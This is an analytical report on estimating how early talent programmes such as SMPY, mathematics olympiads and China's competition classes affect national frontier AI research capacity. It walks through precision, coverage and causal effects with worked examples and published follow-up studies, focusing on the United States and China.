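# Early Talent Identification and National AI Capability: How to Estimate the Effect, with the United States and China as the Main Cases

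## What early talent programmes are and how they could affect national AI capability

An early talent identification programme selects pupils before university for exceptional ability, usually in mathematics or science, and offers them extra training or faster progress. American universities have run searches for gifted children for about fifty years, and the International Mathematical Olympiad dates from 1959. The idea that such programmes could determine which country leads in artificial intelligence is newer.

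Wu (2026), in *China’s genius plan to win the AI race is already paying off*, attributes a large part of China's success in AI to special classes, for which the country picks an estimated 100,000 teenagers a year. The Brookings commentary *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the US–China technology contest centres on the conditions that produce top technical talent, not on chips or subsidies. Qian, in *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"*, calls the Chinese system highly inefficient, mainly because of its human cost, but accepts that it can keep producing top AI researchers, so Wu and Qian could both be right.

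An official or analyst who reads these claims still has to work out whether China's selection of gifted teenagers will win it the AI race, and how anyone could tell. Neither Wu nor Brookings names a measurable outcome or a year, so their claims cannot be checked until someone breaks them into steps and puts a number on each.

### The main kinds of programme

A talent search looks for able children by giving them a test made for older pupils, which educators call above-level testing. On a test for their own age, the ablest children all "hit the ceiling", in the words of the Davidson Institute's *Discovering Highly Gifted Students*. They score near full marks, so a very good twelve-year-old and an exceptional one get similar results. A harder test separates their scores. Lupkowski-Shoplik, Hinshaw and colleagues (2025) argue in *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* that ordinary schools could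 now use the method all year round, whereas universities have mostly used it to fill short courses outside school.

*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) describes the two stages of the American talent searches at the time. Seventh and eighth graders, who are about 12 to 14 years old, could sit a university entrance exam such as the SAT if they scored in the top 3% on their schools' routine tests. Those who did at least as well on the exam as the average university-bound school-leaver were invited to a residential summer programme, where pupils typically covered a full high-school course in three weeks. More than 200,000 young people took part in the searches each year.

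Olympiads are international contests for secondary-school pupils. The two closest to AI in subject are the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which covers programming and algorithms. According to *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), a country can send up to six pupils to the IMO, where they attempt six problems over two days, and up to four to the IOI, where they write programs within a time limit. About half the contestants at each win a medal.

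Far fewer pupils reach the finals than enter the national rounds that feed them. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) chooses the US team. According to its *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), about 300,000 pupils worldwide enter its opening contests each year. The best of them move on to invitational exams, and 500 reach the national olympiad, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A summer training camp and further tests follow (MAA, 2026), and six pupils make the IMO team. Participation varies widely elsewhere. In Brazil about 18 million children enter the national mathematics contest for public schools, while in some countries and subjects only small groups of enthusiasts take part.

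Special schools and classes change a pupil's ordinary schooling for years, while a summer course lasts weeks. China's competition classes, which the press calls "genius classes", train pupils aged about 16 to 18 for the olympiads. The Yau classes, a separate scheme under the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau, start at 12 and aim to produce professional mathematicians. They took in roughly 3,000 pupils a year, according to Caixin's *China Phases Out Elite Math Programs in Push for Educational Equality* (2026), and more than 50 schools were allowed to run them. In April 2026 parents in Beijing learned that the classes would stop admitting pupils there. An estimate of a programme's effect over a decade should therefore allow for the possibility that it will shrink or close.

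Some universities admit gifted pupils early. The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) opened a "youth class" in 1978 for pupils who had not finished secondary school, at the suggestion of the Nobel laureate Tsung-Dao Lee. Its successor, the School of the Gifted Young, still mainly admits pupils who are ready for university before their last school year, but it also takes some exceptional school-leavers. The University of Washington's UW Academy, which began in 2001, admits up to forty 10th graders a year, who leave high school two years early.

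A few governments also recruit people at 17 or 18, just before university. The best-known example is Israel's Talpiot programme, in which the armed forces choose school-leavers, put them through a science degree and then employ them in military research. Talpiot is a borderline case because most of the training happens after school, but it selects students early enough to be included here.

The same teenager may pass through several of these programmes, such as a competition class, then an olympiad, then early admission to a university. Adding up the alumni of each programme will therefore count some people two or three times.

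### From a school test to a frontier model

The final outcome is frontier research capacity, a country's ability to develop AI models at or near the best in the world. A country has a lot of this capacity if its laboratories can train a model a few months behind the leader, and little if it publishes many AI papers but runs its services on foreign models.

The estimate follows pupils through each stage between a mathematics test and a model of that kind. It starts with the number of pupils tested, because a programme cannot find a child whose school never enters the contest. Next comes the number selected, which depends on the stage being counted. At the Hangzhou school that Qian attended, at least 400 pupils entered olympiad training, fewer than 30 might reach the national stage and fewer than five the national teams. The largest of these figures is about 80 times the smallest. The analyst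 has to choose one stage and keep to it, because the success rate of pupils who reach the national teams is a very poor guide to that of the 400 who enter training.

The effect on national AI capability also depends on how much ability the programme develops beyond what pupils would have reached without it, and on whether they then enter AI research. A talented young mathematician may prefer pure mathematics, medicine or a job at a hedge fund. Those who choose AI may work abroad. A researcher who grows up in Wuhan and works in San Francisco adds to American capacity, even if Chinese taxpayers funded their schooling.

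The last two links, computing power and time, are easy to forget because they have nothing to do with schools. AI researchers need large amounts of computing power to test their ideas, so what one more researcher contributes depends on how much the laboratory can spare. Pupils also need time to grow up. A pupil identified at age 12 in 2026 will reach 22, a usual age for a first degree, in 2036. A search among twelve-year-olds that began after 2020 therefore matters little to a forecast about 2030, since almost none of its pupils will have graduated by then.

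Different kinds of programme affect different links. A talent search mostly affects who gets tested and selected, while competition classes mainly aim to develop ability. Early university entry can bring people into the field a year or two sooner. A scheme like Talpiot, which also employs its participants, directly affects what they work on and where. Evidence that one kind of programme works is therefore weak evidence about another.

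### Why one weak link limits the whole

Each link passes on only a share of what reaches it, so the shares multiply. Take an invented country with an invented programme:

| Link | Invented figure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils tested | 100,000 a year | 100,000 |
| Pupils selected | 2% | 2,000 |
| Ability developed (reach research level only because of the programme) | 10% | 200 |
| Entry into AI research | 10% | 20 |
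| Country of work (work at home) | 50% | 10 |
| Contribution, given the computing power available | 40% of a fully equipped researcher | 4 |
| Date of arrival | three yearly intakes old enough by the target year | 12 |

The programme tests 100,000 children a year and by the target year has given the country the equivalent of 12 fully equipped researchers, assuming that 50% of its researchers work in the country. If only 5% did, the total would drop to 1.2, and the programme would have to be ten times as large, with pupils just as good, to get back to 12. Improving a link that is already strong helps much less. Even if all the researchers worked in the country, the total would only double to 24.

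Multiplying the shares is valid only if each one describes the people who remain at that stage. Pupils from the programme plausibly emigrate more often than other graduates, because foreign universities and companies want them more. If so, using the national average share of graduates who stay in the country would make the result too high. The shares can also change together. A country that selects twice as many pupils will probably reach further down the ability range, and if twice as many researchers share the same computers, each will have less computing power.

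Errors multiply as well. If four of the links could each be wrong by a factor of two, the true answer could be up to sixteen times higher or lower than the estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error for the product is about a factor of four (two to the power of the square root of four). For the invented country, that gives a range of 3 to 48 researchers, which is wide but excludes 500.

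### Precision, coverage and cause

Discussions of gifted children often confuse precision with coverage. Precision is the share of selected pupils who later reach a given achievement. If a contest selects 200 pupils and 10 of them become frontier AI researchers, its precision is 5%. Coverage is the share of people with that achievement who were selected as pupils. If the country has 500 frontier AI researchers, including those 10, the contest's coverage is 2%.

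Both fractions have the same 10 people on top and differ only in what lies underneath:

precision = coverage × (number of achievers ÷ number of pupils selected)

In the example, 2% × 500 ÷ 200 gives 5%. The formula is useful because news stories tend to report coverage ("half the laboratory's staff were medallists"), and readers tend to mistake this for precision ("half of medallists end up in such laboratories"). Converting one to the other requires both head counts, which the stories often leave out.

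Selecting more pupils usually raises coverage and lowers precision. If the contest took 2,000 pupils and 40 of them became frontier researchers, coverage would rise to 8% and precision would fall to 2%. Which matters more depends on the purpose. Someone with ten scholarships to award wants precision, but a government that hopes to supply a whole industry from its programme also needs coverage. If its contest accounts for only one researcher in fifty, the other forty-nine must come from elsewhere, however well the contest selects.

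Neither figure measures what the programme caused. To estimate that, an analyst has to separate the selection effect, which is the alumni success that comes from choosing people who would have done well anyway, from the programme effect, which is the success that would not have happened without the programme. If 8 of the 10 researchers in the first example would have ended up in the same jobs from an ordinary school, the selection effect is 8 and the programme effect is 2. Only the programme effect belongs in the chain, and using all 10 would make it look five times as large as it is.

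A programme may have an effect just by finding someone. If a test picks out a girl in a village school who would otherwise have given up mathematics at 15, her later career is part of the programme's effect, even if the classes taught her nothing she could not have learned from a book. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether success in contests causes later achievement, but they suggest two ways it might. Practice at hard problems could make people better researchers, or a good result could keep a teenager in science by building confidence and giving access to scholarships. The distinction matters for policy because a country could probably provide the confidence and the scholarships without two years of intensive training.

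### What a good answer looks like

A useful estimate gives a range for a stated country, outcome and year, and includes the alternative that the programme is compared with. For the invented country it might read: "By 2035 the programme will have added the equivalent of 3 to 48 fully equipped frontier researchers, most likely about 12, compared with leaving the same pupils in ordinary schools." If the country would otherwise have 1,200 such researchers, that is about 1% more, or 4% at the top of the range. The alternative has to be included because the size of the gain depends on it. Compared with spending the same money on university scholarships or on chips, the gain could be smaller or zero.

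The claim that such programmes will *win* the race needs more than this. "Winning" has to be defined as something observable, such as having the best-performing model at the end of a given year. The estimate has to cover both countries, since the rival has talent programmes of its own, and the analyst has to compare the difference between the programmes' effects with the gap from all other causes. An extra 1% of researchers could conceivably tip the balance if the two countries are almost level, but it is hard to see how it would if one has three times the computing power of the other.

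The analyst can also decide what to study next by finding out what makes the range wide. Counting more medals will not narrow a range that is wide mainly because the programme effect is uncertain, and another study of schools will not narrow it if the main uncertainty is who stays in the country.

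## Measuring how well test scores at age 12 predict adult achievement

The best evidence on what an early test score predicts comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed American children with very high scores since the early 1970s. It covers more than 5,000 people, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt Peabody scholars awarded prestigious Dunnette Prize* (2026). The study reports the share of selected children who later reached various rare achievements, so an analyst can take precision from it more or less directly. Coverage takes further calculation, and early tests do much worse on that measure.

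### How SMPY selected and followed its participants

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in September 1971, mainly to find and develop talent for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Stanley used the SAT as his above-level test. The children took it at 12 or 13, when few of them had been taught algebra. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, argue that the SAT therefore tests reasoning more than schooling at that age, because the children have to work out what older pupils have already learned in class.

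The study has five cohorts. Each section of the SAT has a maximum score of 800.

| Cohort | People | Selected in | Age then | Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–74 | 12–13 | 390 in mathematics or 370 verbal (top 1%) | Mostly Maryland |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–79 | 12 | 500 or 430 (top 1 in 200) | Mid-Atlantic states |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–83 | 12 | 700 or 630 (top 1 in 10,000) | Whole United States |
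| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–97 | 12–14 | Top 3% on an ordinary school test | Mostly the Midwest |
| 5 | 714 | 1992 | 23–25 | Place in a top-ranked graduate programme in mathematics, science or engineering | Whole United States |

Researchers recruited the fifth cohort as young adults who were already promising scientists, to check whether they had resembled the talent-search children when they were young. SMPY's researchers planned to survey the other four cohorts at ages 18, 23, 33, 50 and 65. Not everyone takes part each time, so the number of people reported for the third cohort varies from paper to paper.

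### What the participants achieved

*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,650 people from the two oldest cohorts about four decades after they were tested. By then 4.1%, or about 68 people, had tenure (a permanent academic post) at a major research university, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. The whole group held 681 patents. A few prolific inventors can account for much of that total, so the share of people with at least one patent is a better measure.

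The statistician Andrew Gelman, who joined the second cohort at 11, doubts some of the paper's other figures in a blog post. The paper classes a surprisingly large share of participants as chief executives, a category that may include anyone who runs a small business. It also puts the top 1% of incomes among married men in Gelman's cohort at only $400,000, which seems too low for a group with so many doctors and executives. Tenure and patents are safer to use because university and patent records can confirm them.

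The most striking results come from the children in the top 1 in 10,000. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, traced 320 of them after ten years and found them pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the normal rate. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who rises to the top?*, followed the 320 to age 38. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, then looked up 259 people with equally high scores from a separate talent search at Duke University. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, compare the two groups:

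| Achievement | SMPY, 320 people | Duke, 259 people | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% | 1–2% |
| Tenure at any college | 11.3% | 7.5% | – |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% | – |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% | About 1% |

The figure of 7.5% appears twice with different meanings, which are easy to confuse. In the Duke group it represents about 19 people, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 11%.

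The Duke team searched the web for each person's career, as Medical Xpress' *Researchers confirm link between high test scores in adolescence and adult accomplishments* (2016) explains. This method doesn't depend on survey responses, but it can miss people who changed their names or left little trace online, so some of the true rates may be higher. The study repeats SMPY's result with new people, but the team wasn't fully independent because both of SMPY's directors were co-authors.

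### How far the figures can be trusted

Drop-out from the study is the smallest of the problems. When SMPY surveyed the third cohort in 2003 and 2004, more than 80% replied, and 52% of those had a doctorate. Even if none of the others had one, the rate for the whole cohort would still be about 42%.

Comparing these children with the general population is a bigger problem. They entered the talent searches because their schools gave the first test and their families agreed to the second. Such families probably differ from the average in income, education and ambition, all of which help a child get a doctorate, so a rate 40 times the national one partly reflects the children's homes. The right comparison would be with children from similar homes who took the same exam and did badly, but SMPY did not follow any.

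SMPY also has no untreated group. Stanley set out to help the children as well as study them, so many high scorers also had access to faster courses and advice. The 44% with doctorates therefore reflects both who was selected and the help they received. SMPY has compared pupils who skipped a grade with similar pupils who did not, in an attempt to separate the two effects.

Results from one generation may not hold for the next. A footnote in the 2006 follow-up by Lubinski and colleagues gives doctorate rates for three American studies of children in about the top 1%:

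| Study | Began | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terman's study | 1920 | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent (subset) | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, first two cohorts | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

The men's rate barely changed in half a century, while the women's rose about sixfold, presumably because universities and employers had opened up to women rather than because girls in the top 1% had become that much more able. A test score predicts an achievement only if society lets the person attempt it. The share of gifted children who become AI researchers will likewise depend on the jobs and pay on offer when they grow up.

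SMPY's participants, now in their forties to mid-sixties, grew up before modern AI. The study measures success by degrees, patents and professorships, but an AI researcher at a private laboratory may have none of these. A score of 700 on the SAT may also pick out a less exceptional group now, because a twelve-year-old today may have had months of coaching, whereas Gelman recalls that children in the 1970s took the test without any practice. Changes to the scoring in the 1990s also affect the comparison.

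Newer results will not settle this question soon. A paper SMPY published in 2025 covers what its participants, as adults, think of their schooling, but does not update the career figures. The next survey of the 1970s cohorts starts in January 2027 (Benbow and Lubinski, 2026, *Study Updates*), about 15 years after the last.

### Whether scores still matter within the top 1%

Even within the top 1%, children with higher test scores tend to achieve more as adults, contrary to the common belief that ability stops mattering above a certain level. In their 2021 review, Lubinski and Benbow divide more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1%, into four equal groups by their above-level SAT scores at about 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific publication or an income in the national top 5%. The bottom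 quarter still did far better than the general population.

Comparing people within the top 1% gives stronger evidence than comparing them with national averages, because they had all volunteered for the same talent searches. Family background could still explain part of the gap in achievement, if children from richer homes score higher even within this group. University quality probably does not explain it, since similar differences appear among people with the same level of degree from comparable institutions.

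*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviews research on whether the link between ability and creativity fades above some threshold of ability, and finds little consistent support for the idea. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and they placed it at different levels. The review is not fully independent of SMPY, because Wai has co-written a number of SMPY papers and much of the long-term evidence it cites comes from SMPY.

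Raising the cutoff score brings a modest gain. In the first 20 years of follow-up, 30% of those who had scored at least 500 in either section earned doctorates, compared with 50% of those who had scored at least 700. The higher cutoff selects one-fiftieth as many children, and the share who earned doctorates is only two-thirds higher.

### What spatial ability, interests and working hours add

In the late 1970s, 563 participants also took tests of spatial ability, which is roughly the ability to picture objects and rotate them mentally. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. SMPY's researchers tested how well the scores from age 13 sorted these 160 people into four groups: those with publications in the humanities and social sciences, in biology and medicine, or in STEM, and those with patents alone. The SAT math and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation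 between the groups, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. People with patents tended to be stronger spatially than verbally, while those who published in STEM were usually strong in all three abilities.

That is a respectable result over 35 years, but it concerns which fields people succeed in, not how likely they are to succeed. It also suggests that a search based only on mathematics and verbal tests will miss some future inventors.

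Interests also help to predict the field in which people will excel. Another SMPY study followed 677 adolescents who had taken the SAT and filled in a questionnaire about their values at 13. By age 50, 12% had reached what the researchers counted as eminence, such as a full professorship at a leading research university. The combination of abilities and values at 13 distinguished those who became eminent in STEM from those who did so in the humanities or in other fields. Among 605 of the graduate students in the fifth cohort, whom SMPY had assessed at about 25, the same combination distinguished the 20% who were eminent in STEM by age 50 from the rest.

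All 714 of these graduate students were able, so differences in ability explain less of who succeeded. By age 50, the most successful stood out for their stronger interest in science, their weaker interest in everything else and the time they gave to their careers. Long hours may produce good research, but a good research job also gives people a reason to work long hours, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The 2006 survey found average working weeks of 46 to 51 hours, with large differences between individuals, but had too few people in each occupation to test whether hours explained success.

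For an AI estimate, the most useful comparison may be between the graduate students and the children in the top 1 in 10,000. By their mid-thirties, 46% of the children were scientists, engineers or college teachers, against 69% of the graduate students. Many of the others had gone into medicine, law or business. Among the children who had qualified through mathematics, 19% held a patent by then, compared with 27% of the graduate students. Unlike a child of 12, a doctoral student has already chosen a field and gained admission to a department. Enrolments in doctoral programmes are therefore a better guide to the number of AI researchers in 2030 than any test of children.

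### From precision to coverage: a worked example

About 4 million children are born in the United States each year, so the top 1 in 10,000 of a birth year is about 400 children. If 7.5% of them gain tenure, that is about 30 people. The 7.5% rate covers tenure at any college in Duke's data, but only at research-intensive universities in SMPY's.

Thirty people are a small share of all who gain tenure. They would be a tenth of those born in the same year only if just 300 people born that year ever gained tenure, and the United States has thousands of colleges.

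Doctorates and patents allow a proper calculation, because the rate in the whole population is known. The formula from the previous section can be rearranged as

coverage = (precision ÷ rate in the whole population) × share of children selected

SMPY's figures for the top 1 in 10,000 then give:

| Achievement | Among the 400 selected | Among all 4 million | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44%, or 176 people | 1%, or 40,000 people | 0.44% |
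| At least one patent | 15%, or 60 people | 1%, or 40,000 people | 0.15% |

The selected children are 44 times as likely as the average American to earn a doctorate, yet more than 99% of people with doctorates come from outside the group. A better test would hardly raise the group's share, because even if all 400 children earned doctorates, they would make up only 1% of people with doctorates. The group's share would be half as large if the national doctorate rate were nearer 2%, as SMPY's directors put it in 2021.

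The alternative is to select more children. The top 1% of a birth year is 40,000 children. If 4.1% of them gain tenure at a major research university, as in SMPY's two oldest cohorts, that makes 1,640 professors, compared with 30 from the top 1 in 10,000. Precision falls by less than half, while the number of professors rises about 55-fold. This comparison somewhat favors the top 1%, because SMPY counted them at about 50 and the top 1 in 10,000 at 38. But even if the top 1%'s rate were half as high, they would still supply more than 25 times as many professors.

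These coverage figures need adjustment before they are applied to AI. A country might have only a few dozen frontier AI researchers from each birth year, compared with tens of thousands of people with doctorates. If 40 people from an American birth year reached the frontier and 4 of them had been among the 400 selected children, coverage would be 10% and precision 1%. Coverage can therefore be much higher for a very rare achievement, if extreme ability at 12 matters a great deal for it. SMPY cannot show whether it does for AI. That would take evidence on the schooling of people who now work at the frontier.

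### The Nobel laureates whom Terman missed

The best-known failure of early testing came half a century before SMPY. In the 1920s the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman used intelligence tests to select about 1,500 gifted children, most of them Californian, and followed them through life. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who took the tests and scored too low to join, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won Nobel Prizes in physics.

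The coverage formula shows why misses like this are to be expected even from a test that predicts achievement well, although critics often take them as proof that such tests do not work. Suppose that a child in the top 1% is 20 times as likely as the average child to win a Nobel Prize. Coverage is then 20 × 1%, or 20%, so the test misses four laureates in five. Terman's choice of test may also have contributed. It measured general intelligence, and a test with harder questions on mathematics and spatial reasoning might have been better at identifying two future physicists.

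### Whether the best children become the best adults

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025) seems at first to contradict SMPY. Güllich, Barth and colleagues combined data on more than 34,000 top adult performers, including Olympic athletes, chess players, composers and Nobel laureates. They conclude that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. In international sport, for example, 82% of top juniors did not reach that level in adulthood, and 72% of top adults had not reached it as juniors.

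In the terms used here, precision is 18% and coverage 28%. The review merges the two into one measure of overlap, which is equivalent to

overlap = people in both groups ÷ people in either group

For these athletes the overlap is about 12%, so "nearly 90%" are different people. The same review reports that top juniors' odds of competing internationally as adults are 49 times those of other athletes. Both findings can be true because there are so many other athletes. SMPY's doctorate figures show the same pattern more strongly. In the worked example, the 400 children and the 40,000 people with doctorates overlap by 0.4%, so over 99% are different people, even though the children's chances of earning a doctorate are 44 times the average. Güllich and colleagues write that their evidence does not conflict with the better odds of early top performers.

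The overlap measure also depends heavily on the sizes of the two groups. The review, which uses SMPY's data among others, finds that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for salary are 99% different people. But there are five such adults for every such child. Even if every one of these children later earned a top salary, the overlap could not exceed 20%, and the groups would still count as 80% different. Salary is a weak proxy for scientific achievement in any case.

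Researchers still disagree about how early ability relates to achievement at the very top. SMPY's directors hold that more early ability is better throughout the range. The review reports that the relationship reverses among the highest adult performers, with the very best slightly weaker when young than those just below them. At age 14, the chess players who ranked in the world's top three over the past decade had been rated 62 points lower than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but this comparison involves only 24 players. Similarly, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had fewer citations early on than 1,595 nominees who never won.

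The evidence on scientists concerns the citations of adult researchers, so it does not bear directly on tests at age 12. The nomination process could also produce the negative relationship. A scientist can be nominated for a long and much-cited record or for one great discovery, and the prize rewards discoveries. Among nominees, the winners would then tend to have weaker early records, even if a strong early record helps scientists in general. The reviewers reject two other statistical explanations, a narrow range of performance and regression to the mean, because they say neither fits a negative relationship, but that objection does not apply to selection through nomination.

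Junior champions have usually practised one discipline intensively, whereas SMPY's children sat an exam on material that most of them had never studied. A high score after years of training may be weaker evidence of a child's potential than the same score without training. If so, the review's warning applies more to programmes that select children for trained performance than to above-level testing.

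The reviewers advise against using top early performance to select pupils at all. That is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 49-fold odds, at least for a programme with few places. Their evidence better supports letting people also join later, at 16, 18 or 22. If most of the eventual best are outside the group selected at 12, a country gains more from later entry than from trying to perfect the first test.

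## Measuring what olympiad results predict

SMPY provides little evidence about the rarest achievements because it follows only a few hundred people with extreme scores. Olympiads are a second source of evidence. Contestants from every country attempt the same problems, and the organisers publish each person's name, country and score. A researcher can therefore take everyone who competed in 1990 and look up what they had done by 2015. The full list includes contestants who were less successful later, whereas a search that starts with famous scientists and checks whether they won medals finds only the medallists who became famous.

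Taking part is a stronger sign of ability in some countries than in others because competition for places varies widely. Comparing contestants by score reduces this problem, but scores still reflect both ability and training, and some contestants have trained for years.

National medal tables are a weaker predictor than individual scores. *Medal Factories* (Agarwal, Gaule and Lee) finds that population and income explain about half of the variation in countries' results, in both science olympiads and Olympic sports. Better results also do not necessarily mean more researchers at home. *From Medals to Momentum* (Lee, 2025) finds that in countries whose IMO results improved, later contestants were more likely to go abroad for their first degree.

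### What each extra point predicts

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They searched for each name in a database of mathematics doctorates and counted each person's mathematical papers and citations up to 2015. They also noted who had won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, or given an invited talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is also an honour.

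The maximum score at the IMO is 42, and the average in this group was 16. After allowing for each contestant's country and year, Agarwal and Gaule estimated how later achievement rose with each extra point:

| Achievement | All contestants | Change with each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point |
| Invited speaker at the Congress | 1% | +0.1 percentage points |
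| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points |
| Mathematical publications | – | +2.6% |
| Citations of them | – | +4.3% |

A contestant who scored 26 was about 10 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than one who scored 16. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easy ones.

The estimate for the Fields Medal is much less certain than the one for doctorates, because a share of 0.2% is only about nine people. The straight-line fit also gives anyone who scored below about 9 a negative chance of the medal. The real chance probably stays close to zero over most of the score range and rises steeply near the top.

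These results do not necessarily contradict the reverse pattern that Güllich and colleagues report at the very top. Their review starts with outstanding adults and examines their earlier records, while Agarwal and Gaule start with teenagers and follow their later achievements. A country choosing whom to support also has to start with young people and predict what they will achieve.

Agarwal and Gaule also compared the medallists with about 89,000 other people who took mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010. IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. The fifty-fold figure covers only the 145 gold medallists who took a mathematics doctorate. About 380 contestants won gold, so if the rest had no chance of a Fields Medal, a gold medallist's advantage at 18 is closer to 20-fold. That is still large, given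 that everyone in the comparison group already had a doctorate from a leading department.

The medal itself might help a career, for example by impressing a university. *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), an earlier draft of the same paper, tests this by comparing contestants who scored just above and just below the medal cutoff. The two groups are almost equally good, and those just above the cutoff did not do noticeably better later, which suggests that the medal itself made little difference. But both groups had trained for the IMO, so the comparison cannot show whether the training made a difference.

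### Equal scores in rich and poor countries

Contestants with the same score had quite different careers depending on where they came from. Agarwal and Gaule grouped countries by the World Bank's income categories for 2000 and compared each group with high-income countries, where 26% of contestants took a mathematics doctorate:

| Country's income group | Doctorate in mathematics | Log of publications | Log of citations |
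|---|---|---|---|
| Upper middle | −4 points | −0.083 | −0.171 |
| Lower middle | −10 points | −0.194 | −0.321 |
| Low | −15 points | −0.337 | −0.560 |

Agarwal and Gaule describe the bottom row as 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations, but these percentages are approximations. A difference of −0.337 in a natural logarithm is a fall of about 29%, because e^(−0.337) is 0.71, and the same conversion gives about 43% for citations. Agarwal and Gaule also added one to every count before taking logarithms, to keep people with no publications in the sample, which makes the exact percentages harder to interpret. A safer summary is that contestants from poor countries published roughly a third less and received roughly half as many citations.

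Medallists from low-income countries were no more likely than those from rich countries to work in other academic subjects, so a move into other research does not explain the gap. The data also show no clear difference in industry employment. The gap could come from weaker universities at home, the need to earn money sooner, or heavier contest training, if it raised scores without raising research ability. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The 2018 draft reports that the gap narrowed over time, though not among the highest scorers.

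An analyst should therefore not apply American success rates to Chinese medallists of the same period. China won 54 IMO gold medals between 1981 and 2000, twice as many as the United States, but it was still in one of the two lower income groups in 2000. China has since become much richer, so the gap from that period may overstate the disadvantage of its current medallists.

Careers also differ between girls and boys with similar results. *Career Paths of European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* compares EGMO medallists with matched male IMO contestants and finds that the girls were less likely to study mathematics at university. Women have historically made up less than 10% of IMO contestants, so any programme that relies on the IMO reaches few women.

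### How many prize winners had medals

Agarwal and colleagues extended the question from mathematics to science as a whole in the 2024 draft of *Finding Young Einsteins*. They listed all 37,244 people who competed in the international olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics or biology up to 2022. They then chose 126 scientific awards, mainly by how many people read about them on Wikipedia, and checked which winners since 2010 had been contestants.

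Olympiad alumni had won 107 of the 2,124 prizes, or 5%. In mathematics, IMO alumni alone had won 12.6%. These are shares of prizes, so someone who won three is counted three times. In total, 1,744 people won prizes.

The latest version, from September 2025, has higher figures. Agarwal and colleagues now report that medallists win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes, and that 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists win a major one. In the 2024 draft, the second figure was 1 in 56, or 1.8%. Careers cannot have changed that much in ten months, so the difference probably comes from the choice of prizes or the method of counting. The newer figures are preferable, but the second should carry a wide margin of error because it rose by about two-thirds between drafts.

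About 50 people win gold at the IMO each year. At a rate of 3%, one or two of them will later win a major prize, while people without any olympiad medal win 90% of the prizes. The 2024 figures imply about one future winner among each year's gold medallists, with 95% of prizes going to people without a medal. On either set of figures, a government that supported only gold medallists would miss nearly all future prize winners.

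A single country can win at most six IMO golds a year, which at a rate of 3% would produce one prize winner every five or six years. China won 27 more gold medals than the United States between 1981 and 2000. Even if medallists from both countries had the same chance of winning a prize, that lead would produce less than one extra prize winner.

Coverage is much higher for the Fields Medal. IMO medallists won 12 of the 22 awarded between 1994 and 2014, and two of the four winners in 2026 had IMO golds, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). The Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians around 40 or younger, which favours people who start early, so the "half of Fields Medallists" figure often cited in articles about olympiads is a poor guide to science in general.

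The claim that gold medallists are many times as likely to win prizes depends just as heavily on the comparison group. The 2024 draft allows three comparisons:

| Comparison group | How many times as likely an IMO gold medallist is to win a major prize |
|---|---|
| Alumni of ten leading universities | 70 |
| Alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 40 |
| Alumni of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | 15 |

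The university groups include students of every subject, most of whom never intended to become scientists. Caltech, where nearly everyone studies science or engineering, is the closest to a fair comparison, and the advantage is smallest there. It might be smaller still in a comparison with only mathematics and physics students.

The rate of one in 56 counts only prizes from 2010 to 2023, so the share of gold medallists who ever win one must be higher. The contests have also grown, from about 345 participants in 1985 to 1,800 in 2022, and many of today's prize winners were teenagers when the contests were small. As the larger year groups grow older, medallists may well win a bigger share of prizes, but each medallist's chance of winning one could fall.

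### Why prizes are a weak guide to AI

Science prizes mostly reward published discoveries, but researchers at private AI laboratories do much of their work in teams and keep some of it secret. The 2024 draft mentions that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, took part in olympiads. Founding a laboratory contributes a lot to frontier research capacity but may never bring a scientific prize.

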